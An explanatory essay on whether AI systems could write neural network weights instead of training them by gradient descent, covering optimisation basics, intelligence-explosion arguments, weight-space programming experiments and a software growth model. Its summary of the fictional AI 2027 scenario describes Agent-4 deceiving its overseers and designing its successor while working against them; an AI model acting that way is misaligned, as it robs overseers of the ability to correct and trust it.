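# The intelligence explosion and AI-written weights: could AI replace gradient descent as the way AI is made?

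## How neural networks get their weights, and the ways an AI could take part

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers start with random weights and adjust them with a procedure called gradient descent, which runs for weeks or months using an enormous amount of text and other data. The finished network can write software and carry out research, so it might help to make the next network, which might then do the same job better. An old hypothesis, the intelligence explosion, holds that this loop could make AI progress accelerate sharply. In one version of the hypothesis, AI systems will eventually write their successors' weights themselves, without gradient descent.

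### Weights, loss and one step of gradient descent

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. In a language model, the input numbers represent a stretch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The network computes the output through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The same code can translate French with one set of weights and produce gibberish with another.

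The smallest possible neural network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. In this example, its job is to triple numbers, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function turns that error into a single number, the loss, which training is meant to reduce. A common choice is the square of the error, which here gives a loss of 16.

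Gradient descent needs one more quantity, the slope of the loss: how much the loss changes for each unit of change in the weight. Nudging *w* from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 16 to about 15.84, so the slope is about −16, and calculus gives exactly that (2 × input × error, or 2 × 2 × −4). The rule is to move the weight against the slope, by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

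new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings *w* to 2.28 and a third to 2.57. Each step closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps *w* is about 2.99. A somewhat larger learning rate would get there faster, but at 0.3 the first step moves *w* to 5.8, the loss nearly doubles, and every further step increases it. Gradient descent takes many small steps because the slope describes the loss only close to the current weight. Someone who knew that the task was to triple the input could have set *w* to 3 directly.

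A network with billions of weights has a slope for each of them, and the gradient is the full list of slopes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, using a few times as much computation as making the prediction. Every weight then changes slightly. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Developers also compute this loss on text kept out of training, to check that the network has not merely memorised. OpenAI recently published such a measure, on code, for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka takes it as evidence that this kind of training still brings improvements (Raschka (2026),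 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

### From one step to a training run

Developers rarely release the records of a large training run. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models, the largest with about 379 billion weights. Pre-training, the main phase of that model's training, took 450,000 steps. Each step averaged the loss over about 33.6 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at roughly 125,000 tokens, so one step covers the equivalent of about 270 copies of the poem, and all of pre-training about 120 million.

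The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, but each of the team's Nvidia H200 chips holds only 141, so the team spread the model over servers of eight chips each. The chips within a server split each layer's weights, different servers work on different pieces of text, and at the end of every step the chips combine their gradients into one shared update. Extra chips can shorten a step, but the steps must still run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

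The update rule, AdamW, is a refinement of the rule above. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and of their squares, and uses them to scale that weight's next change. People designed it by hand, with only a handful of settings, and they still have to monitor training when they use it. Near step 199,555 of one phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from a saved copy of the weights, but the jump came back at nearly the same place in most of the replays, until a restart from some 3,500 steps earlier got past it. In all, the team had to rewind beyond the latest saved copy 40 times.

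Shorter stages follow pre-training. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and further gradient steps make the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies this way, then merged them into one model in a few minutes by doing arithmetic on their weights. So a modern training recipe already includes a step that sets weights without using gradients, though that step only combines weights that gradient descent produced.

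Training a leading model takes about three months, according to the research organisation Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). Newer figures for leading models are scarce. The research group Epoch AI finds that training times at the frontier have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If that growth continued, runs in late 2026 would take five or six months. But the six runs in Epoch AI's table that used the most computation, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, took between 89 and 104 days, with no upward trend, so three months remains the safer figure. K2-Horizon's training time is not a useful guide to that of leading models, because its pre-training used only about a tenth of the computation that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4, by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active weight per token).

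### Outer and inner loops

Gradient descent is one way for a system to learn, and it can run inside another learning process. The standard comparison is with evolution, which works over many generations to shape a brain that can learn. The animal then learns within its lifetime where the water is and which berries make it ill. Evolution is called the outer loop, and the animal's own learning is called the inner loop.

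In a language model, gradient descent plays the part of evolution. The inner loop is learning from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A trained model given five examples of a made-up code will often decipher a sixth, although its weights have not changed. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, much as an animal's knowledge of its water holes does not pass into its genes.

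The labels "inner" and "outer" are relative, however, and gradient descent can also be the inner loop. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes any learner as two functions. The first, *g*, turns the data for a task, *D*, into a stored description of the task, θ = *g*(*D*). The second, *f*, uses θ to answer a new query *x*, giving *f*(*x*, θ). In ordinary training, *g* is gradient descent and θ is the set of weights. In learning from a prompt, *g* does almost nothing, θ is the examples themselves, and *f* is a trained network that draws the lesson from them. *g* can also be a trained network. An outer loop then trains *g* on many tasks, and afterwards *g* supplies weights for new ones. Human researchers form the slowest and outermost loop, changing the training method from one year to the next.

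### Four levels of AI involvement

An AI system could take part in this process at four points, which differ in how much of gradient descent the AI replaces. The one-weight network, starting from *w* = 1, shows the difference.

| Level | What the AI does, on the tripling network | Where gradient descent remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves the recipe | Changes the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.125, so that the first step lands on 3 | It sets all the new network's weights |
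| 2. Supplies a learned update rule | A trained network receives the slope, −16, and outputs the change, +2 | Slopes at every step, and usually in training the rule |
| 3. Generates weights | A trained generator receives the example (2 in, 6 out) and outputs 3 in one pass | In training the generator |
| 4. Writes weights | A language model reads "triple the input" and writes 3 | In training the language model |

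The recipe at level 1 is everything people decide before and during a run: the network's architecture, the update rule and its settings, the code, and the data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better architectures and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far below frontier scale and used fairly easy tests, so the exact ratio may not hold for frontier models. AI systems already do some of this work. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 unsupervised attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record.

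At level 2, the AI replaces a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW with a learned optimiser, a trained network that computes how to change each weight. In the form that Mittal and colleagues describe, a learned optimiser takes the target network's gradients as input and works step by step, so training still needs data, a loss and backward passes. The hope is that training will take fewer or better steps.

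At level 3, the new network has no training run of its own. Its weights are the output of another trained network, called a weight generator or hypernetwork. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers came to treat collections of trained networks as data from which a generator can learn what working weights look like. Some generators take examples of a task as input, and others take a description. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a system that compiles a plain-language request, such as flagging the important lines in a log file, into a small neural component that runs on the user's own machine. Training the generator still takes computation, so the overall saving depends on how many networks it then produces.

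Level 4 got its present name, weight-space programming, in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch by reasoning about what each part should compute. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) strictly defines the practice as a language model writing the weights with no gradient training and no fitting on data. A level 3 generator has learned patterns from many examples of weights or tasks, whereas the writer at level 4 is supposed to work from an understanding of what the weights do.

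"Understanding" is the contested word in that definition. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model might find a helpful edit by trying changes and keeping those that score well. This kind of search would avoid gradients, but it would be closer to evolution than to engineering. A result therefore counts as level 4 only if the experimenters ruled out such a search.

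Real systems can also span levels. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills 97 percent of a new model's stored weights without a gradient step. Gradient descent then trained the rest, a network of 103 million weights. The program fills its tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, which counts as fitting on data by the strict definition. So although the method resembles level 4, the AI's contribution is closer to a new architecture, which belongs to level 1.

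All four levels depend on gradient descent at some point, since even GPT-6 Astra was made by ordinary training. They differ in whether every new generation needs it again. At levels 1 and 2, every generation needs gradient descent, or at least its gradients. A weight generator could do without it only by generating a better weight generator, and a language model only by writing a network good enough to write the next one. The networks written so far are a long way from that. One that plays Go has about 1.5 million weights, roughly a 250,000th as many as the largest K2-Horizon model.

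### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, with each improvement helping to make the next. A model that redrafts its own essay improves the essay but not its ability to redraft, so it doesn't qualify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve. A model that finds a better way to filter training data would qualify if its successor, trained on that data, were better at finding such methods.

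In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also distinguish two kinds of self-improvement in the 1,250 recent papers they surveyed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external test, while open-ended self-improvement also changes the test or the improvement process itself. Nearly all the published work is bounded.

An intelligence explosion, a term that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply. Even with recursive self-improvement, progress slows if each advance makes the next one harder to find and the improved systems are not better by enough to compensate. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data drive the acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

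Improving the training recipe is enough for recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, provided that the gains feed back into further improvement, so an AI doesn't need to write weights. Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion assumes that AI systems take over AI research, find better training methods, and use gradient descent to train each successor from scratch. In Forethought's model, the time this loop takes, called the generation time, consists of research time and retraining time. A system able to generate or write its successor's weights would cut the retraining time.

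## The case that AI-designed successors will outpace trained ones

Long before anyone trained a large neural network, people argued that machines would design better machines. Defenders of the modern argument expect more than a saving in retraining time. They hold that a designer who understands a mind can improve it in ways that a search by small steps cannot, and that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would speed up progress more than anything before it.

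### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, first made the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report on early neural networks. He predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In his better-known 1965 version, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

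The argument shows that such a machine would be a better designer than any person. It does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how long each would take to build. If the first redesign raised ability by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, and each later one by half as much as the one before, even an infinite number of redesigns would raise ability by only about 21 percent in total.

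The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, fills this gap with two assumptions. One is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The other is that the method behind the first human-level AI is "extendible", meaning that its makers can easily improve it. Chalmers counts machine learning as extendible because people who have built an AI this way can usually improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. His version of the argument therefore doesn't require an AI to create its successors without training.

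Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky began to write about a "seed AI", a program built from the start to understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI could begin well below human ability in most subjects, as long as it could program well enough to improve its own code. Each rewrite would make it a better programmer, and the next version would be ready as soon as the new code ran. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the programs that could modify or improve themselves and found none that did so recursively.

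### Evolution, brains and culture as optimisers

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book, Yudkowsky gave his main reason for expecting an intelligence explosion. He described the history of life as a series of optimisers, meaning processes that pick out rare, successful designs from a vast number of possible ones. Each optimiser worked faster than the one before, but none could do much to redesign itself.

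| Optimiser | How it searches | What it improves | What stays nearly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Mutation, recombination and selection, over generations | Bodies and brains | Mutation and selection |
| An animal's brain | Learning and planning, within a lifetime | The animal's behaviour | The design of the brain |
| Human culture | People pass on discoveries, including better ways to make discoveries | Knowledge, tools and methods | The design of the brain |
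| A self-redesigning AI | Deliberate changes to its own learning and reasoning | Its own design, along with everything else | Physical limits |

Evolution took billions of years to produce animals with complex brains. A cat's brain can solve in an afternoon a problem that would take evolution many generations, but the solution dies with the cat. Language let people keep one another's solutions, and science improved the way they look for new ones. Progress accelerated each time. Yet the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago, so all of this acceleration came from an optimiser whose core design barely changed. Yudkowsky expected a break with the past once the optimiser could improve its own core.

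He defended the idea of such a break in *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary dialogue set before human civilisation. A believer predicts that the new hominid brains will soon transform the world. A sceptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The sceptic reasons well from the record but turns out to be wrong. The dialogue shows that a long, steady record can end abruptly, but it doesn't show how to tell a real break from a mistaken forecast of one.

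Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a process that is good at improving other processes is turned on itself, it should either stall or "FOOM", his word for explosive growth. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

A small equation shows where this claim comes from. Let *y* be an AI's ability at AI research, starting at 1, and let the speed at which *y* grows be

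d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵃ

The exponent *a* combines two opposing effects: a better researcher works faster, and the remaining improvements are harder to find. If people with unchanging brains do all the research and the problems stay equally hard, *a* is 0 and ability rises in a straight line. If the AI does the research, the result depends on *a*:

- At *a* = 0.5, each doubling of ability takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress becomes ever more sluggish.
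- At *a* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- At *a* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and ability would become infinite after one full unit if no physical limit stopped it.

Growth is steadily exponential only if the exponent *a* is exactly 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that value. But growth can look steady for a long time if *a* is close to 1. At *a* = 0.95, each doubling takes only 3.5 percent longer than the last, and after a thousandfold gain in ability, doublings still take just 1.4 times as long as at the start. The claim that an AI must stall or explode therefore holds on any practical timescale only if *a* is well away from 1, and the 2008 post contains no measurement of *a*.

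In the same debate, Yudkowsky discussed two attempts at self-improvement that had stalled. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had his team build computer tools that would help them build better tools. In Yudkowsky's view, this loop was too weak to cause an intelligence explosion because a better text editor speeds up editing but not thinking. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making rules, but it soon ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Both explanations are plausible, but he offered them after the fact, and no number of failures could disprove a theory that allows for both stalling and explosion.

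In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the theory easier to test. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to build a better mind. His evidence includes the fossil record. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find, at least for evolution. Critics reject evolution as a guide to machine learning altogether. Yudkowsky himself treated the evidence as open to dispute, and proposed that each side write down its own curve of returns so that historical data could prove it wrong.

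### What deep learning changed

Deep learning removed two things that a seed AI was supposed to have: source code that explained its design and a quick way to try out changes. Most of a modern AI system's abilities lie in weights that no programmer wrote, not in its source code. The files of the largest K2-Horizon model contain 758 gigabytes of numbers without comments or labels. A single weight may contribute to many unrelated abilities, so a change that helps one can damage others. Even a successful redesign of the training code leads to a better model only after another training run.

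One way defenders have restated the argument is to drop the requirement that the AI edit itself. Programmers can still read architectures, training code and data-filtering methods, so an AI can improve these and then train a successor. This keeps the feedback loop but loses the speed of direct self-editing. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) observes that it also stretches the word "self", since people now apply "self-improvement" to AI systems that write more and more code without human supervision. A model that speeds up its company's training software improves its successor's prospects without changing itself.

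Other defenders treat the weights as a program in a difficult language, which is the premise of *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Irie and colleagues built networks that keep changing all of their own weights while they run, an idea that dates from the 1990s. The networks do this without calculating slopes, but they must first be trained by gradient descent to make useful changes. The self-modification is therefore an inner loop, with gradient descent as the outer loop.

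In a third restatement, gradient descent builds the first AI that can do research well, and that AI then studies networks like itself until it can turn their weights back into something an engineer could redesign. The seed AI therefore appears at the end of the deep learning era instead of replacing it at the start. This version avoids the objection that today's networks are unreadable, because only a future AI has to be able to read them. But it also weakens the original claim. An AI that could decipher a network that large would already be an extraordinary researcher, so AI progress might have accelerated sharply before any AI learned to redesign itself.

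### The argument in five premises

With these changes, the argument for AI-designed successors comes down to five premises:

1. **Gradient descent is a slow and simple search.** Its simplicity is a fact about the method. Whether it is slow is an empirical question that depends on the alternatives.
2. **The search method can itself be redesigned.** Human researchers have already shown this.
3. **Much faster routes to good weights exist.** This is empirical, and for large, general models nobody yet knows.
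4. **Capable AIs can find those routes.** This too is empirical and open.
5. **Each gain shortens the next round of improvement.** This is empirical and a matter of degree, because the gain has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next step.

Gradient descent is fast compared with evolution. Evolution gets little information from each animal beyond whether it left offspring, while one backward pass gives gradient descent a slope for every weight. But defenders of AI-designed successors say gradient descent is slow compared with a designer who understands the task well enough to know the answer, and who could write a 3 into the tripling network straight away.

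Researchers have replaced the update rule several times, most recently with Muon, which some laboratories use instead of AdamW. Takehi and colleagues call such rules "tiny" because each packs a few simple human assumptions about learning into a short formula. In principle, a far richer rule could replace them, or an AI could consider each change to the weights.

The case for faster routes rests partly on the structure that trained networks share. A 2026 position paper, *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, argues that good networks occupy small, highly structured regions of the space of possible weights. If so, a system with a model of that structure could describe a good network with far fewer numbers than the network has weights, and could find the right region without a long search. According to the paper, generated weights often match the results of fine-tuning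 (further training an existing model on a narrower task) with orders of magnitude less computation. That evidence concerns adapting models that gradient descent had already trained, which is much easier than producing a capable model from scratch.

Training from scratch also repeats work. A successor to the largest K2-Horizon model, trained in the same way, would start from random weights and relearn French grammar, the boiling point of water and everything else its predecessor had learned. An AI that understood how its own weights store this knowledge could, in principle, copy it into a better design and focus its effort on what was new. Human engineers do something similar when they reuse tested code in a new program. But nobody can yet find and extract most of the knowledge in a large model.

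The last premise turns a single improvement into an explosion. Suppose an AI needs twelve months to produce its first successor, and each later successor takes half as long as the one before. The whole series, however long, then fits into two years. If each successor instead takes 10 percent longer than the one before, progress slows even though every generation is better than the last. A faster way to set weights shortens only the training part of each round, so it cannot guarantee that the rounds will keep getting shorter.

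The premises about faster routes set this view apart. Someone who rejects them can still expect better training methods to drive an intelligence explosion. The premises also don't guarantee an explosion, because the switch to written weights could speed up AI development once, and later improvements could become steadily harder to find.

### Agent-5 in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a work of forecasting fiction, gives the fullest recent account of how an AI might redesign itself. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. Early in 2026, an OpenBrain model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

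Training produces all of these gains. Agent-2 learns almost continuously through reinforcement learning. Agent-3 improves in repeated cycles: copies of the model think for a long time about hard tasks, then gradient steps teach the model to reach the same results quickly. By the autumn, the company is running short of chips for experiments, and Agent-4 is nearing the limits of its basic design.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, despite evidence that it is working against them. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor. In November 2027 it works out how its own circuits work and untangles them, as a programmer might tidy up a badly written program. The result, Agent-5, is partly a neural network and partly conventional software. Agent-4 has turned many of the weights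 into code that a programmer could read, though it is very long and obscure.

Agent-4 gets there through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The route has four steps:

1. **Interpret tiny models.** Agent-4 runs huge numbers of small experiments to explain puzzles such as grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, and superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.
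2. **Distil tiny models.** It uses those explanations to write efficient, understandable algorithms for tasks such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.
3. **Scale the techniques.** It finds out which methods still work on larger networks and develops them until they can handle very large ones.
4. **Distil Agent-4.** It applies the surviving methods to itself and identifies its own important circuits.

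Agent-4 has an enormous supply of skilled labour but too little computing power for all the experiments it would otherwise run, so it favours interpretability research, which depends more on thinking. Agent-4 is also trying to deceive the people overseeing it, who find this kind of work hard to follow.

*AI 2027* gives two technical reasons why a network redesigned in this way would be more capable. The first is that gradient descent is a local search, which makes small changes that help immediately and can get stuck where further changes bring little improvement. Suppose the loss has one valley whose floor is at 0.6 and a deeper one whose floor is at 0, with a ridge between them. If gradient descent starts on the wrong side of the ridge and takes small steps, it will settle at 0.6, because every path from there to the deeper valley starts uphill. A designer who knew where the deeper valley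 was could place the weights there directly.

The scenario's example is the human eye, whose flaws evolution has never corrected. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. An engineer could reroute them, but evolution would have to do it through small changes that each worked at least as well as the last. The analogy is weaker for large neural networks because gradient descent, with billions of weights to adjust, can usually find some direction that lowers the loss, so it is less likely to get completely stuck. The scenario's argument depends only on the milder claim that training can spend a long time making slow progress on a mediocre design.

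The second reason is that trained models often learn a collection of narrow tricks where an exact, general method exists. Arithmetic is the standard example. When Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59, they found one set of circuits estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit. A pocket calculator follows a single procedure that works for any two numbers it can hold. A language model can use a calculator as a separate tool, but each call takes time. A designer who understood the network well enough could build the calculator into it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that more complicated mental operations also have general forms that training misses.

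This reason is strongest where people already know the exact method, as they do for addition. Nobody has an exact method for judging whether a proof is promising or a joke is funny, and for such abilities a large collection of learned tricks may be the best any designer can do. The scenario also doesn't explain how Agent-4 replaces its important circuits with code that works better, because the four steps end with Agent-4 identifying those circuits.

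*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. It presents its story as one of many possible futures, and compares predicting the actions of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It also treats as plausible that progress during 2027 would be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. It estimates when AI would reach each level of ability by asking how long human researchers would need to get there, then adjusting for help from AI. These dates don't depend on an AI rewriting its weights, so they would not be evidence for AI-written weights if they proved right.

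The dates by which the authors expect AI to beat top human experts have since moved later during 2025, then sharply earlier, and by November 2026 all fell between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). They made the latest change mainly because the research organisation METR found that AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That finding supports the early part of the scenario, in which AI systems speed up research on trained models, but it is not evidence about whether a model could do what Agent-4 does in the scenario's November.

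### Weight-space programming enters the argument

Until late 2026, the idea that an AI could rewrite a network from an understanding of its parts appeared almost entirely in scenarios. Experiments by Takehi and colleagues then gave its defenders some evidence, as GPT-6 Astra read and wrote the weights of small networks and edited a small language model. The team predicted that language models which "deliberately reason about their weights" would soon optimise neural networks in place of hand-designed rules such as AdamW. If this happened at scale, the premises about faster routes would be true.

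A day after the experiments appeared, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) wrote in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a superhuman ability to improve language models could set off recursive self-improvement. But he argued that the experiments showed no such ability. The small networks that GPT-6 Astra identified came with labelled inputs, which made it fairly easy to see which parts of the game each weight responded to. The language model it repaired had a specific fault, a tendency to get stuck in loops. He thought a smart human researcher could have done all of this work.

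Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the repair in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They showed that it amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's internal signals in a chosen direction, and described GPT-6 Astra as acting like a clever researcher.

These criticisms weaken the claim of a new kind of ability more than the case for AI-designed successors. Agent-4's advantage in *AI 2027* comes partly from numbers and speed, and a model that matched a clever researcher at editing weights could also run in thousands of copies. The greater obstacle is the size of the networks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found in *WeightBench* that leading models could write small control networks but could not yet reliably patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. A designer that could not tell the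 difference would waste much of its effort because it would not know when to give up on a plan.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which appeared later the same month, is the most direct attempt so far to have a model improve itself. It applies the method to the language model that does the editing, and also tests the model on a damaged copy of itself. Repairs are easier to judge because they can be compared with the undamaged original. An intact model has no such target, so it has to work out what a better version would be. For the improvement to be recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, the edited model would also have to be better than the original at making the next edit.

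## The case that an intelligence explosion can run on gradient descent

An AI could design a better successor by improving the training recipe, as human researchers do, without understanding any of the weights. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over this work and do so much more of it that progress accelerates sharply, while gradient descent still sets the weights. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the fullest statement of this view.

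Better recipes have long made training more efficient while still using gradient descent. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

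AI could also supply a large research workforce, because a company that has trained a leading model can use the same chips to run copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take about a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that models as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's. Forethought warns that the first such models might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

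### The growth model

Forethought uses "software" to mean everything besides chips that drives AI progress, including training methods, data, prompts and the programs around a model. It models all of this as one quantity, *A*, the amount of useful work AI can do with a given amount of computation.

The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. If *L* is the amount of research labour, then

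growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

where *k* is a constant and ^ means "to the power of". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41 percent, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same workforce improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is twice as good.

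While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, labour depends on the compute available to run AI researchers, *C*, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

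With *C* fixed, only *A* can change. If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises its growth rate. If λ is smaller, each improvement lowers the growth rate, and if the two are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate.

Forethought combines the exponents into one number, the returns to software research, *r* = λ ÷ β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data, before AI has taken over any research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* is 2.

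The letter *r* can cause confusion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses it for the exponent in the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, which is the exponent *a* in the equation behind Yudkowsky's "stall or explode" argument. In the growth model, that exponent is 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 when the ratio λ ÷ β does, but otherwise the two numbers usually differ. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. The published estimates of returns to software research are for the ratio.

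### Three doublings

Suppose that AI has just taken over AI research, the first doubling of software takes one month, and λ is 1. At *r* = 0.7, software doubles 0.7 times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so one software doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, doublings of effort. This means cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^1.43, or 2.69, for each software doubling, which needs 2.69 times as much new work as the one before. At *r* = 1.4, the factor is only 1.64. In both cases, the AI workforce doubles whenever software does.

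| Software doubling | AI workforce | Work needed at *r* = 0.7 | Time at *r* = 0.7 | Work needed at *r* = 1.4 | Time at *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 month |
| Second | 2 | 2.69 | 1.35 months | 1.64 | 0.82 months |
| Third | 4 | 7.25 | 1.81 months | 2.69 | 0.67 months |

The first three doublings take 4.2 months in total at *r* = 0.7 and 2.5 months at *r* = 1.4. The gap widens with each doubling, and the tenth alone takes 14 months at *r* = 0.7 but five days at *r* = 1.4. Taken literally, the model at *r* = 1.4 fits infinitely many doublings into six months, so some physical limit must stop the process before then.

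Progress is still fast at first when *r* = 0.7, the case Forethought calls a "fizzle". Software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months, which Forethought compares, very roughly, to a year of today's AI progress, including gains from new chips.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ how sharply. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a λ of about 0.3, after allowing for duplicated work and the role of experiments in research. At that value, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the one before when *r* is 1.4, instead of 82 percent. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the one before, instead of 35 percent.

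### Improvements that need no training run

In the growth model, every improvement takes effect at once, but a better training recipe helps only after another training run. Some other improvements do work immediately. A prompt can draw out abilities a model already has. For example, users found that early language models reasoned better when told to think step by step. Scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model, can give it a web browser or link several copies into an agent that solves problems no single copy could.

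More efficient inference (running a finished model) adds directly to the research workforce. Engineers can send easy tasks to a smaller model, save the results of calculations an agent would otherwise repeat, remove weights that contribute little, or store each weight less precisely. The largest K2-Horizon model, for instance, uses two bytes per weight and takes up 758 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, it would take up 379 gigabytes, so the same memory could hold two copies.

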